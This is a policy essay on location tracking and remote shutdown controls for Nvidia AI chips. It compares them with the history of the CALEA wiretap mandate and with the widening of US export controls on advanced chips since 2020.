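The suspicion seems to have begun with American politicians. When members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the technology to carry it out already existed. Newsroom America noted that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A Chinese official who read these statements could reasonably have wondered whether Nvidia's chips had features the company did not advertise.

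The same month, the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The government had halted those sales in the spring. Nvidia estimated that the halt lowered its revenue forecast by about $8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

On 31 July the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues". Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that the chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of a chip. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quoted Paul Triolo, a China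 technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who doubted that Nvidia had deliberately built in a back door and pointed to the lack of detail.

The claim about location was exaggerated but had some basis. Petrie, the designer of the embedded off-switch, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary secret key was already inside its processors. Researchers had also demonstrated the ping on the H100, which is closely related to the H20. But the key can't be used to locate a chip until someone installs the software and runs the servers needed to ping the chip.

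There was no comparable evidence for remote shutdown. American researchers had written about it, and the regulator may have mistaken a proposal for a description of existing chips, or found it useful to treat it as one. Transformer pointed out that the tracking bill itself did not require a kill switch.

Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that a GPU relies on its server for communications, so a data centre that blocks outside connections also blocks any command to shut the chip down. The designer of a remote control would have to decide in advance what the chip does when it receives no messages. If it keeps running, isolating the data centre defeats the control. If it stops, it needs regular messages to keep working, much like a chip with an expiring licence, and one commenter said that anyone testing the chip would easily notice those messages. The commenters had not examined an H20,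 but their reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024 and would probably have noticed if the chips needed such messages, but they could not have ruled out a shutdown feature added in a later update.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered within a week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post published in English and Chinese. David Reber Jr, its chief security officer, wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial was mainly meant for Beijing, but "should not" was also a response to Washington, where the White House had confirmed it was considering chip tracking.

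Most of the post is about security. A switch that lets a government stop a GPU also gives hackers something to steal, and Nvidia's GPUs run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres. Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, with stored keys that would let the government read the messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let outsiders tamper with it. Reber added that the government's access alone undermined users' confidence. That loss of confidence is closer to the problem of function creep than the flaws are, since users presumably also doubted what the lawful holders of the keys would do. Tech Policy Press had already published a similar objection to location tracking, which warned that a system for finding chips could reveal sensitive sites to attackers.

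Nvidia's denial is somewhat credible because a company that lied about a kill switch would risk lawsuits and its remaining Chinese sales, and a laboratory that took the chip apart might discover the lie. But the post offered no outside audit, and it hardly addresses location tracking, half of the regulator's complaint, unless "spyware" covers it. Tom's Hardware read the post as rejecting hardware-level tracking too, though nearly all of Reber's argument concerns controls that disable a chip.

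Some people had defended a GPU kill switch by comparing it to the features that let phone owners find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replied that those features are optional software under the owner's control, whereas a hardwired switch is like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This reply doesn't separate whether the control is in hardware or software from whether the customer can refuse it. The first matters a good deal for hijacking, because a company can patch bad software much more easily than a bad circuit. The customer's power to refuse matters more for function creep. Nvidia defended optional software and attacked compulsory hardware, but it didn't address compulsory software, which is cheaper to deploy than new hardware and which Nvidia later adopted.

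### Why buyers act before any misuse

A buyer who waits for proof that a control is dangerous may get it on the day the chips stop working, when it is too late to replace them. It therefore makes sense to act on a suspicion, depending on what acting costs. Let p be the buyer's estimate of the chance that somebody uses the control against it during the chips' working life, L the loss if that happens, and C the extra cost of relying on another supplier. If nothing else separates the suppliers, the buyer does better to switch when

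p × L > C.

Suppose a cloud company puts the chance at 2% and the loss at $5 billion. It should then be willing to pay up to $100 million extra to avoid the risk. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a suspicion that nobody can prove could still lead a company to place a large order with another supplier.

A denial like Nvidia's can only lower p, and p also depends on things Nvidia doesn't decide, such as what Congress requires next year. Meanwhile, C falls as rival chips improve. In 2025, Transformer considered whether tracking might drive foreign buyers to Huawei, and noted that Chinese chips were far behind in quality and scale. A vague fear would not have persuaded many companies to give up Nvidia's chips then, but Nvidia could lose more customers to the same fear as the gap narrows.

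A buyer can also keep the supplier and demand proof that the chips have no such controls, but the absence of a feature is hard to prove. One of Schneier's readers proposed grinding down sample chips layer by layer to look for extra circuitry. Finding none would reassure the buyer about those samples, but not about the next firmware update. The buyer could instead cut the chips off from outside networks, which blocks pings and shutdown commands but doesn't stop a licence from expiring. Isolation also creates a problem for the American government, because a location check can't distinguish an honest customer who isolates its chips out of caution from a smuggler.

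### What China did next

Most of China's actions after it questioned Nvidia look like import rationing, which we would expect if Beijing's aim was to build up Chinese chipmakers, regardless of what any test of the chips found. If fear of a hidden switch drove the policy, we would expect Beijing to test the chips and to keep them away from its most sensitive institutions first.

Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying H20s after the summons, which fits either explanation. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip, with a 25% tariff. Beijing reportedly approved purchases by three large Chinese technology firms the same month. It would probably not have done so if it were convinced that Nvidia hid kill switches in its products.

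Chips were slow to arrive after the approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company had an American licence, understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. That condition offers little protection against remote disablement, since Washington can reach a data centre abroad at least as easily as one in China. Beijing might still have worried more about infrastructure at home. But keeping the chips abroad does protect Chinese chipmakers from competition at home, and it still gives ByteDance and Tencent computing power they need.

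By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). AsiaOne attributed the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology. Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not explain why.

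Some Chinese buyers bought the chips despite having strong reason to fear an American tracker. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to the Chinese military acquired H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. The university may have kept the chips off the internet, and one purchase is weak evidence about the Chinese military as a whole. Smugglers' customers are better evidence because there are so many of them, and they bought even though their chips would be the first targets of any American control.

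Nvidia's loss of market share in China is also a poor measure of distrust. According to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, its share of the AI server market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers had 41%. But American export controls on these chips began in 2022 and kept Nvidia's best products out of China for three years before the regulator complained about back doors. Chinese companies would have bought more domestic chips in those years even if they had trusted Nvidia completely.

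Distrust and industrial policy can't be fully separated, though. Washington had stopped H20 sales in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again in the summer, which gave Beijing a reason to want domestic suppliers even if the chips had no hidden switch. Beijing most likely distrusted American policy more than it distrusted the chips. If so, the alleged back door would have been a convenient argument to use on Chinese companies that still preferred Nvidia.

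### From opt-in software to a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in late 2025, a few months after Reber's post. It was largely opt-in for its first year, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be, much as the ping does, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also offers it as an open-source project, so wary customers should be able to inspect the code. Martin reported that in May 2026 Nvidia was advertising it as a way for customers to see all their GPUs at once, monitor their health and confirm that nobody had tampered with them. All of this fitted Reber's description of acceptable software.

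That changed with the requirement of 30 November 2026 for foreign neoclouds, which Nvidia tied to audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and included location checks. Nvidia announced the change openly, but the neoclouds lost the right to refuse. A neocloud that had installed the software to look after its hardware would now be using it to satisfy another country's auditors.

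Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, but Nvidia was under pressure from BIS and House lawmakers. On 16 November BIS had issued a 132-page rule without the usual public consultation. The rule required new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to TechPowerUp, it also required a licence to supply any data centre in the world that sold large amounts of computing to companies from countries already barred from buying the chips. House lawmakers were meanwhile investigating Nvidia's business dealings (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Jensen Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim his admission to the Senate in December 2026 would contradict. Nvidia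 therefore had good reason to make its own tool compulsory before Congress or BIS designed one for it.

Customers may make a voluntary tool compulsory for one another. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approved for GPUs. The reseller would be volunteering this promise, but once some applicants make it, an applicant who doesn't will look suspicious to a licensing officer, and applicants will have little real freedom to refuse. The same could happen with usage reports or any other optional control that an official would like to see.

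Rudometkin also worried that the new rules might end up "vilifying an entire region", since honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round. These customers show the effect of distrust more clearly than Chinese ones do, because their government isn't trying to replace Nvidia with a national champion. So far they seem to be complaining but complying, although one reseller's remarks in the first days of a policy are weak evidence. C is high for a Malaysian cloud company because Chinese chips are still behind. L is fairly low for a tool that only reports location, but an off-switch would raise it enormously.

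The regulator's claim about tracking was overstated as a description of the H20 in 2025, but it has proved fairly accurate as a forecast of Nvidia's policy. There is still no evidence for its claim about remote shutdown, and the November announcement doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial. Reber's other assurance, that Nvidia's monitoring software runs with the user's knowledge and consent, is now weaker. Nvidia could reply that a neocloud consents when it signs the contract, but the neocloud has little choice when Nvidia is the only supplier with the product it needs.

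## Wiretap capabilities that telephone companies had to build

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. This capability, which engineers call lawful intercept, is probably the closest American precedent for a chip-level control, because Congress made private companies add a function in advance so that officials could later use it on customers who didn't want it. The law is more than thirty years old, which is long enough to see which of its sponsors' promises lasted.

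### The bargain of 1994

Tapping a telephone once took little more than finding the copper wire that ran to the suspect's home. Digital switches, mobile networks and features such as call forwarding made tapping harder. After the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly, the FBI also had to deal with many companies instead of settling such problems privately with one. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), sets out the evidence that persuaded the committee to act.

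An informal FBI survey found 91 cases in which technical obstacles had kept police from fully carrying out a lawful surveillance order. Some people still doubted there was a problem, so the FBI asked police agencies again and reported 183 cases. In 54 of these, the largest group, a mobile network could not handle enough taps at once. Only 10 involved call forwarding. The FBI gave Congress the details on condition that nobody published them, so outsiders could not check the cases. But Congress's own auditors also found real obstacles, and the head of the telephone companies' trade association conceded that police would probably lose the ability to tap some new services. The need was genuine, although 183 cases is not many for a country with thousands of police forces.

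CALEA required each telephone company to be able to isolate one customer's calls and pass them to the police as they happened. The company also had to supply "call-identifying information", which mostly means who called whom. It had to do this without alerting the target or exposing anyone else's calls.

The Act gave police no new power to wiretap, and they still needed a court order or other legal authority. A company employee had to switch on each tap, so police could not do it remotely. Police could not dictate how companies designed their equipment or block a new service because it was hard to tap. The government would pay to upgrade existing equipment, and the bill authorised at least $500 million for this. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, testified that police would get no more and no less information than before. The committee therefore called the requirements "both a floor and a ceiling"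 and asked everyone involved to read them narrowly.

Earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee took to mean every business and institution in the country. The 1994 bill covered only common carriers, the companies that carry calls for the general public, and exempted "information services". The committee listed internet service providers and the online services CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online as exempt. These companies would have to help with a court-ordered wiretap but would not have to design their systems to allow one. The day after Congress passed the bill on 7 October, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1994), a digital-rights group, stressed that the design requirements did not apply to online services such as the internet.

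The exemption probably did much to help the bill pass. The broad proposals had failed, while the narrow one passed about two months after it was introduced. But the same definitions let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone industry, get around the exemption. It could treat another company as a carrier if the company's service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it was in the public interest.

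### Mobile location and the FBI's punch list

Congress let the industry write the technical standard first, which took two years of proceedings and negotiations with the FBI. According to a timeline in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the industry's standards body asked the FCC in April 1998 to decide whether the standard went too far or not far enough, and to suspend enforcement in the meantime. Privacy advocates wanted the FCC to remove a requirement to give police the location of mobile phones. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more capabilities, known as the punch list. In 1999 the FCC kept the location requirement and added six of the nine, two of them only in part.

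The location requirement covered the antenna tower that a mobile phone used at the beginning and end of each call. The House Judiciary Committee had written that companies would have to identify the numbers on a call "but not the physical location of targets", and its version of the bill excluded location from call-identifying information. The Act that Congress passed in 1994 had only a narrower limit, under which police could not get location with a pen register order alone. A pen register records the numbers someone dials, and to get an order for one, an officer need only certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. In 1999 the FCC relied on this change in wording to require location, arguing that the limit would have no function unless call-identifying information otherwise included it.

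The FCC also argued that little had changed, because police had always been able to work out a caller's location from a landline number, and the nearest cell tower was the mobile equivalent. That comparison is reasonable for a single call, but a month of tower records gives a rough map of where a phone's owner has been, while a landline number gives only one address. The FCC did accept some limit, since it refused a request from the New York police to pinpoint phones by triangulation throughout a call.

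Telephone companies and privacy groups challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the court accepted the FCC's reasoning on location. It also left in place a requirement that companies hand over entire data packets, including both the address and the message, even though police might have permission to see only the address.

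The judges threw out four of the punch-list capabilities. One would have given police every digit that a suspect pressed after a call connected. Those digits can be telephone numbers, but they can also be bank account numbers, voicemail passwords or prescription numbers. The Act required the FCC to protect communications that police had no authority to intercept, and when the judges asked how it had done so, its lawyer mentioned "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The FCC had also failed to explain why the cost was acceptable. By its own conservative estimate, the punch list increased the cost of the basic standard by more than 45%.

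Within two years, in April 2002, the FCC adopted the four capabilities again, with fuller reasons that the Federal Register (2002) summarises. The FCC redefined the origin of a call as a party *or place*, so the information identifying a call no longer had to be a telephone number. It cited the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, which broadened what a pen register could collect. It also observed that five manufacturers had already put all six capabilities into a single software upgrade, so removing some of them might save no money.

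That last argument is a reason to doubt that courts will keep chip controls narrow. By the time the judges struck down the requirement, manufacturers had already developed software to meet it. The FCC could then cite that software's existence as a reason to reinstate the requirement.

### Broadband and internet telephony

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to the internet. The FCC agreed in 2005, and its order covered broadband access and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. The companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, and the FCC declined to relax that deadline in its *Section 107(c) and Section 109(b) Petitions* (2006).

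The FCC first had to overcome CALEA's exemption for information services. In 2002 it had classified cable broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term almost identically. For CALEA's purposes, it divided broadband into two parts. A company's email storage and web hosting remained exempt, but data transmission came under CALEA because it replaced the telephone line that people had used for dial-up internet. The House Judiciary Committee had described the replacement clause as covering a service that replaced local telephone service for a substantial portion of *the public* in a state. The FCC applied it to a service that replaced a substantial portion of the telephone's *functions*, which can happen much sooner.

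Universities, worried about the cost of rebuilding their networks, were among those who sued. They lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The majority relied on the Chevron doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they preferred another. Judge David Sentelle noted that CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so it could cover part of a company's business. The 1996 law lacked that wording and had a different aim, deregulation.

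Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, called the FCC's reading "utter gobbledygook". The Act defined an information service as one that a company offers "via telecommunications". If the FCC could remove the telecommunications from every such service and regulate it separately, the Act's exemption for information services would cover nothing. Edwards conceded that covering broadband might well help the police but thought the FCC would have to ask Congress for the power. He agreed that the FCC could extend the Act to internet telephony, which does the same job as a telephone and which the FCC had never classified as an information service.

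Senator Patrick Leahy, the Act's main sponsor, sided with the dissent. He said the ruling stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006). The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, replied that the ruling would let court-ordered surveillance keep pace with technology.

Edwards's reading of the exemption seems better, since the congressional committee listed internet service providers as exempt. But the FCC's position was stronger than Leahy made it sound. In 1994 most people who used the internet at home connected over a telephone line, which CALEA covered. When customers moved to cable, police lost that guaranteed point of access, although Congress had never voted to take it away.

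### Which steps changed the bargain

Extending the Act to internet telephony plainly closed a loophole, since a suspect could otherwise have escaped it by buying a different telephone. The punch-list items about conference calls and call forwarding also closed loopholes, since the committee had named those features as reasons for the bill.

The FCC's rule on dialled digits went further. It covered many tones meant for the recipient's own equipment, which the committee had written should not count as call-identifying information. Mobile location is the clearest case of function creep. It gave police a new kind of information, but the FCC justified it as equivalent to something they already had, which is close to what Koops meant by a large step that passes for a small one. The courts and the FCC did limit this access. Police needed more than a pen register order, and they learned only which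 towers a phone used at the start and end of a call.

Whether extending the wiretap requirements to broadband counts as function creep depends on how broadly we state their original purpose. The FCC was closing a loophole if Congress wanted to preserve court-ordered wiretaps as technology changed, but it broke the agreement if Congress wanted to keep telephones tappable and leave the internet alone. The 1994 record supports both readings. The extension was also easy to notice, since more than 40 parties sent the FCC thousands of pages of comments before it decided.

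Police used the new access for the same purpose as before, surveillance under legal authority. But eleven years after the Act passed, the promise about who would have to provide that access no longer held. A chip law could change in the same way. The Chip Security Act's exclusion of gaming cards is firmer than CALEA's exemption, but its open-ended list of destinations of concern works much like CALEA's replacement clause. A country could be outside the system when its companies buy their chips and be added a few years later, even if the only purpose was still to catch smugglers.

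CALEA's purpose also depended on other laws, because the Act made companies build the capability while separate statutes determined what a judge could authorise. When Congress widened those statutes in 2001, the same equipment could be used for more kinds of surveillance, and the FCC cited the change to support a broader standard. The Chip Security Act's tracking system would have the same weakness, because Commerce could use it for any export rule it makes.

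### Intruders in the wiretap systems

The people who extended the system in the examples above had lawful control of it, but in two famous cases, people without such control hijacked lawful intercept systems.

The first happened in Greece. Ericsson, the Swedish company that supplied Vodafone's switches, included intercept software in its product because operators in many countries needed it. Vodafone's Greek company had not ordered the intercept function, so its network had the software but not the companion system that would have shown staff which taps were running. Intruders secretly activated the software in 2004 and tapped about a hundred mobile phones until the company discovered them in March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several cabinet members. Greek authorities later suspected American intelligence officers.

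Of the two cases, this one better supports critics of built-in controls, because the intruders used the intercept function itself, which would have been much harder to write from scratch. It also shows that a feature can do harm before a customer turns it on, and a dormant function can be more dangerous than an active one if its owner has no reason to monitor it.

The second case is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. Its intrusions into American telecommunications companies became public in September 2024. The hackers had been inside at least nine companies, some of them for years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. They got records of whom people had called, when and from where, and sometimes intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including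 Donald Trump and JD Vance. The FBI confirmed in 2025 that the hackers had also copied some information from the systems that American police use for wiretaps.

The hackers got in through publicly known weaknesses that the companies could have fixed, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). They could have stolen call records even if Congress had never passed CALEA, so opponents of lawful intercept who blame the Act for the whole breach go too far. But the wiretap systems gave the hackers more to steal. A list of the people under surveillance could tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI had found, and a network built without such systems would hold no such list.

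The US government responded by extending CALEA again, this time to improve security. The change would have turned a rule about who may activate a wiretap into a broader cybersecurity law. The Act requires companies to ensure that nobody activates a tap on their premises without lawful authority. On 16 January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that this duty required them to secure their networks against unlawful access in general. It also proposed that they certify every year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks.

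A new majority at the FCC reversed the ruling in November 2025. It said its predecessors had turned a provision about one part of the network into rules for every part, and that companies had voluntarily agreed to patch equipment faster and tighten access. This reading of CALEA was much narrower than the FCC's in 2005. Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that the hack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary security standards and an optional certificate.

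Thirty-two years after Congress made the companies build wiretap access, the government still relies largely on their goodwill to secure it. The companies had reason to fight the security rules, which would have cost them money. The broadband rules also cost them money, but the FBI and the Justice Department supported those. Police complain as soon as a wiretap fails, but a company with poor security may hear no complaints for years because the people whose calls it has exposed do not know.

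### The limits that held

In CALEA's defence, police still need a judge's approval to listen to a call, and for that they must show probable cause and explain why ordinary methods would not work. They did not gain the power to design networks or veto new services, and none of the extensions let them use the capability without legal process. The Act also addressed a real problem, because a court order is of little use if nobody can carry it out. An investigator could fairly say that extending the mandate to internet telephony in 2005 prevented many more failures like those the FBI had collected in 1994.

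The certification required for a pen register is much weaker than a wiretap warrant. This difference made the dispute over dialled digits important, because the FCC's rule would have let police use an order meant for telephone numbers to receive some of what people keyed in when they called their banks.

The limit on encryption lasted best. CALEA does not make a company decrypt a customer's messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. A service whose users alone hold the keys therefore has no decrypted messages to hand over. The FBI complained from about 2010 that its investigations were "going dark", and members of Congress tried to change the rule. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill in 2016 that would have made companies provide readable data when a court ordered it. A 2020 bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act,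 had a similar aim, but neither became law. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, federal cybersecurity officials advised prominent people to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which the phone companies cannot read.

The wording may explain part of the difference between this limit and the exemption for internet companies. The encryption clause set a specific factual test, and Congress gave the FCC no power to extend the duty to decrypt. The exemption used a broad category that regulators had to interpret, and the Act also let them add new kinds of carrier. But encryption also had powerful defenders in the technology industry, whose customers included banks and the government, and even a well-drafted clause might not have lasted without that support.

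The Clipper chip, which Nvidia's Reber cited against kill switches, had already shown how strong that opposition could be. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls. Two agencies would each keep half of the key to every chip and release it only with legal authority. The government never required private buyers to use Clipper, but it hoped to make the chip the standard by buying it in bulk. Critics feared that a full mandate might follow. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted the chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access, and the plan had failed within a few years.

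Splitting the keys between two agencies persuaded few people, perhaps because both belonged to the executive branch. A buyer who distrusts a government gains nothing from requiring two of its departments to agree. Supporters who want several countries to share authority over chip controls have at least recognised this problem.

Clipper failed in the same years that CALEA passed, probably because customers could refuse Clipper. Anyone who disliked it could buy another product or none, but a telephone customer in 1994 could not choose a network without lawful intercept, because every company had to have it. AI chips fall between the two, since Nvidia's customers have few good alternatives now but may have more later.

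### What carries over to chips

The most reliable limit on lawful intercept was that police had to justify each wiretap to a judge. Current plans for chip controls include no equivalent requirement. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could add a country to its list without justifying the decision to anyone outside the department. If it later acquired an off-switch, it might not need anyone else's approval to use it unless Congress required that.

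Chip controls would also affect different people. Telephone users were mostly Americans, with constitutional rights and votes. Telephone companies, universities and privacy groups challenged the FCC on grounds those users would have shared, and partly won in 2000. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia has no vote in American elections and would depend largely on its supplier to bring such a case.

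Courts have become less deferential to federal agencies since 2006, but the change could help chip buyers less than almost anyone else with a complaint against an agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine, so a judge hearing the broadband case today would have to decide which reading of the law was best and might well side with Edwards. But the 2024 decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which does not apply to export controls.

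Chip controls are milder than wiretaps in other respects. A wiretap captures what people say in private, while a ping gives only a processor's rough location. Misuse of an off-switch would also be easier to detect. Prime Minister Karamanlis had no way of noticing that his phone was tapped, but a cloud company would know within minutes that its chips had stopped, even if it didn't know who had stopped them. However, someone could misuse location checks and usage reports as quietly as a wiretap.

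A wiretap, however, leaves the telephone working. Police can abuse it to learn secrets or build a case, but they cannot use it to halt a customer's business. An expiring licence or an off-switch on a chip can do that, and whoever controls it can threaten a shutdown even if they never carry it out.

The Greek case may be the most relevant to foreign buyers. Ericsson put the function in its switches because some customers needed it, and a customer that had not ordered it was harmed. A chip company that ships the same firmware everywhere could expose its customers in the same way. The distinction between authorised extension and hijacking would also look different from abroad. If an American official shut down a foreign data centre under a valid American order, the US government would consider the official's control of the system lawful. The host country's government, which had authorised nothing,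 might see little difference between that official and the people who tapped the Greek prime minister's phone.

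## American export controls, from security rule to bargaining tool

BIS, which would run the tracking scheme in the Chip Security Act, already decides who outside the United States may buy advanced AI chips. It has changed its rules a great deal since 2020. Some of the changes resemble the extension of wiretap rules to internet telephony, because BIS was trying to stop an existing restriction from becoming useless. But since 2025 the government has also imposed, lifted and suspended export controls to get things it wanted, such as rare-earth minerals from China and a share of chip companies' sales.

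### What the 2018 Act permits

Most of these rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's statement of policy resembles a purpose limitation. The government may restrict exports only after considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary to prevent a foreign military gain that would harm American security, to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States", or to meet an international obligation.

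More specific aims follow, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and protecting human rights, and some are partly economic. The Act treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a matter of national security, and says this leadership depends on American companies being competitive abroad. The aims do not include raising money or winning tariff concessions. The 1979 law that the Act replaced had also allowed controls to prevent shortages at home, but Congress left that purpose out of the new statement.

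Foreign policy is a broad purpose, though, and an official could describe almost any bargain with another government as serving it. The Act also says that officials may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. If every rule had to serve every objective, hardly any would be lawful, since few rules restrict weapons, protect human rights and help NATO forces work together all at once. A court would probably read the clause more loosely, but few cases get that far because most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to export controls.

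The rule on licence fees is much more precise. The Act's licensing section forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. Even so, after seven years the government found a way to be paid for licences. We might have expected the rule to hold, because CALEA's most durable limit, the one on decryption, was also among its most specific.

The conflict between security and sales is older than the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing the two as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades. In 2025, officials began to treat the controls themselves as something to trade.

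### How an American rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

An ordinary export control applies to goods that leave the United States, and to foreign products that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts. A foreign direct product rule can cover goods that a foreign company makes in its own country without any American parts.

Such a rule usually has two tests. To meet the product test, an item must be the direct product of particular American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is a product of that technology. To meet the destination test, the item must be going to a particular country, company or use. If it meets both, the foreign manufacturer needs an American licence to ship it.

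Suppose a Taiwanese factory wants to make a chip to a Chinese company's design and send it to Shenzhen. Even if no American handles the chip, the factory needs US permission if it uses a machine built on American technology and the Chinese company is on a US restricted list. The factory could break this rule without breaking Taiwanese law, but BIS could then cut off its supply of American machines, software and spare parts. The rule works abroad because foreign factories depend on those supplies, and chip-level controls would work abroad for the same reason.

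BIS used this method against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2020. It had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, in 2019. According to *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an analysis from the American law and policy forum Just Security, the original reason was that Huawei had diverted American technology to Iran. Huawei kept getting chips from foreign factories, so in May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that those factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology. In August it added chips designed by anyone if Huawei was a party to the sale.

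Both steps widened the restrictions on Huawei by closing loopholes in the listing. But by then officials' main justification had shifted from Iran to espionage, because Chinese intelligence might put back doors in Huawei's network equipment. Beijing made a similar accusation against Nvidia five years later.

In 2024 Congress wrote a foreign direct product rule for Iran into law and set limits on it. The law makes exceptions for food, medicine and ordinary communications. The Secretary of Commerce must explain any waiver of the requirements to four congressional committees, and the authority expires after seven years. BIS can write rules of similar reach for other countries without these limits.

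In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, which on its face included a Chinese company running a Chinese chip in China. The warning infuriated the Chinese government, which had agreed a trade truce with Washington only days earlier. Just Security could not establish whether the American negotiators knew the warning was coming.

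### Redrawing the limits on AI chips

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, whoever the buyer was. The rule was new in targeting a whole class of commercial chip, but its stated purpose, keeping technology from a rival's armed forces, was traditional. China encourages its civilian and military industries to share technology, so a rule aimed at the military had to restrict civilian companies too.

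A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two thresholds. One was for how fast it exchanged data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then offered China the A800, which had the same TPP but didn't need a licence because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

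A year later BIS stopped using the data-exchange threshold, which brought the A800 under the rule. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might reach China. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the October 2023 package as closing loopholes and noted press reports that BIS expected to update the rules at least annually. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 fell just under a cut-off of 2,400 in the new rule.

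This was almost entirely loophole closing, and an official who wanted to stop it would have had to accept that Nvidia's engineers could design chips to get around the policy. But it also extended the rule from China to dozens of other countries in a year.

The purpose of export controls was widening at the same time under President Biden, who presented them as security measures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, his administration's restrictions covered Gucci and Versace handbags as well as weapons factories. Just Security describes the aim as inflicting economic pain on Russian and Belarusian elites, which governments more often do through sanctions. It also finds that the justification for the chip rules expanded from concerns about China's military to winning the AI race, and that allies began to suspect commercial motives.

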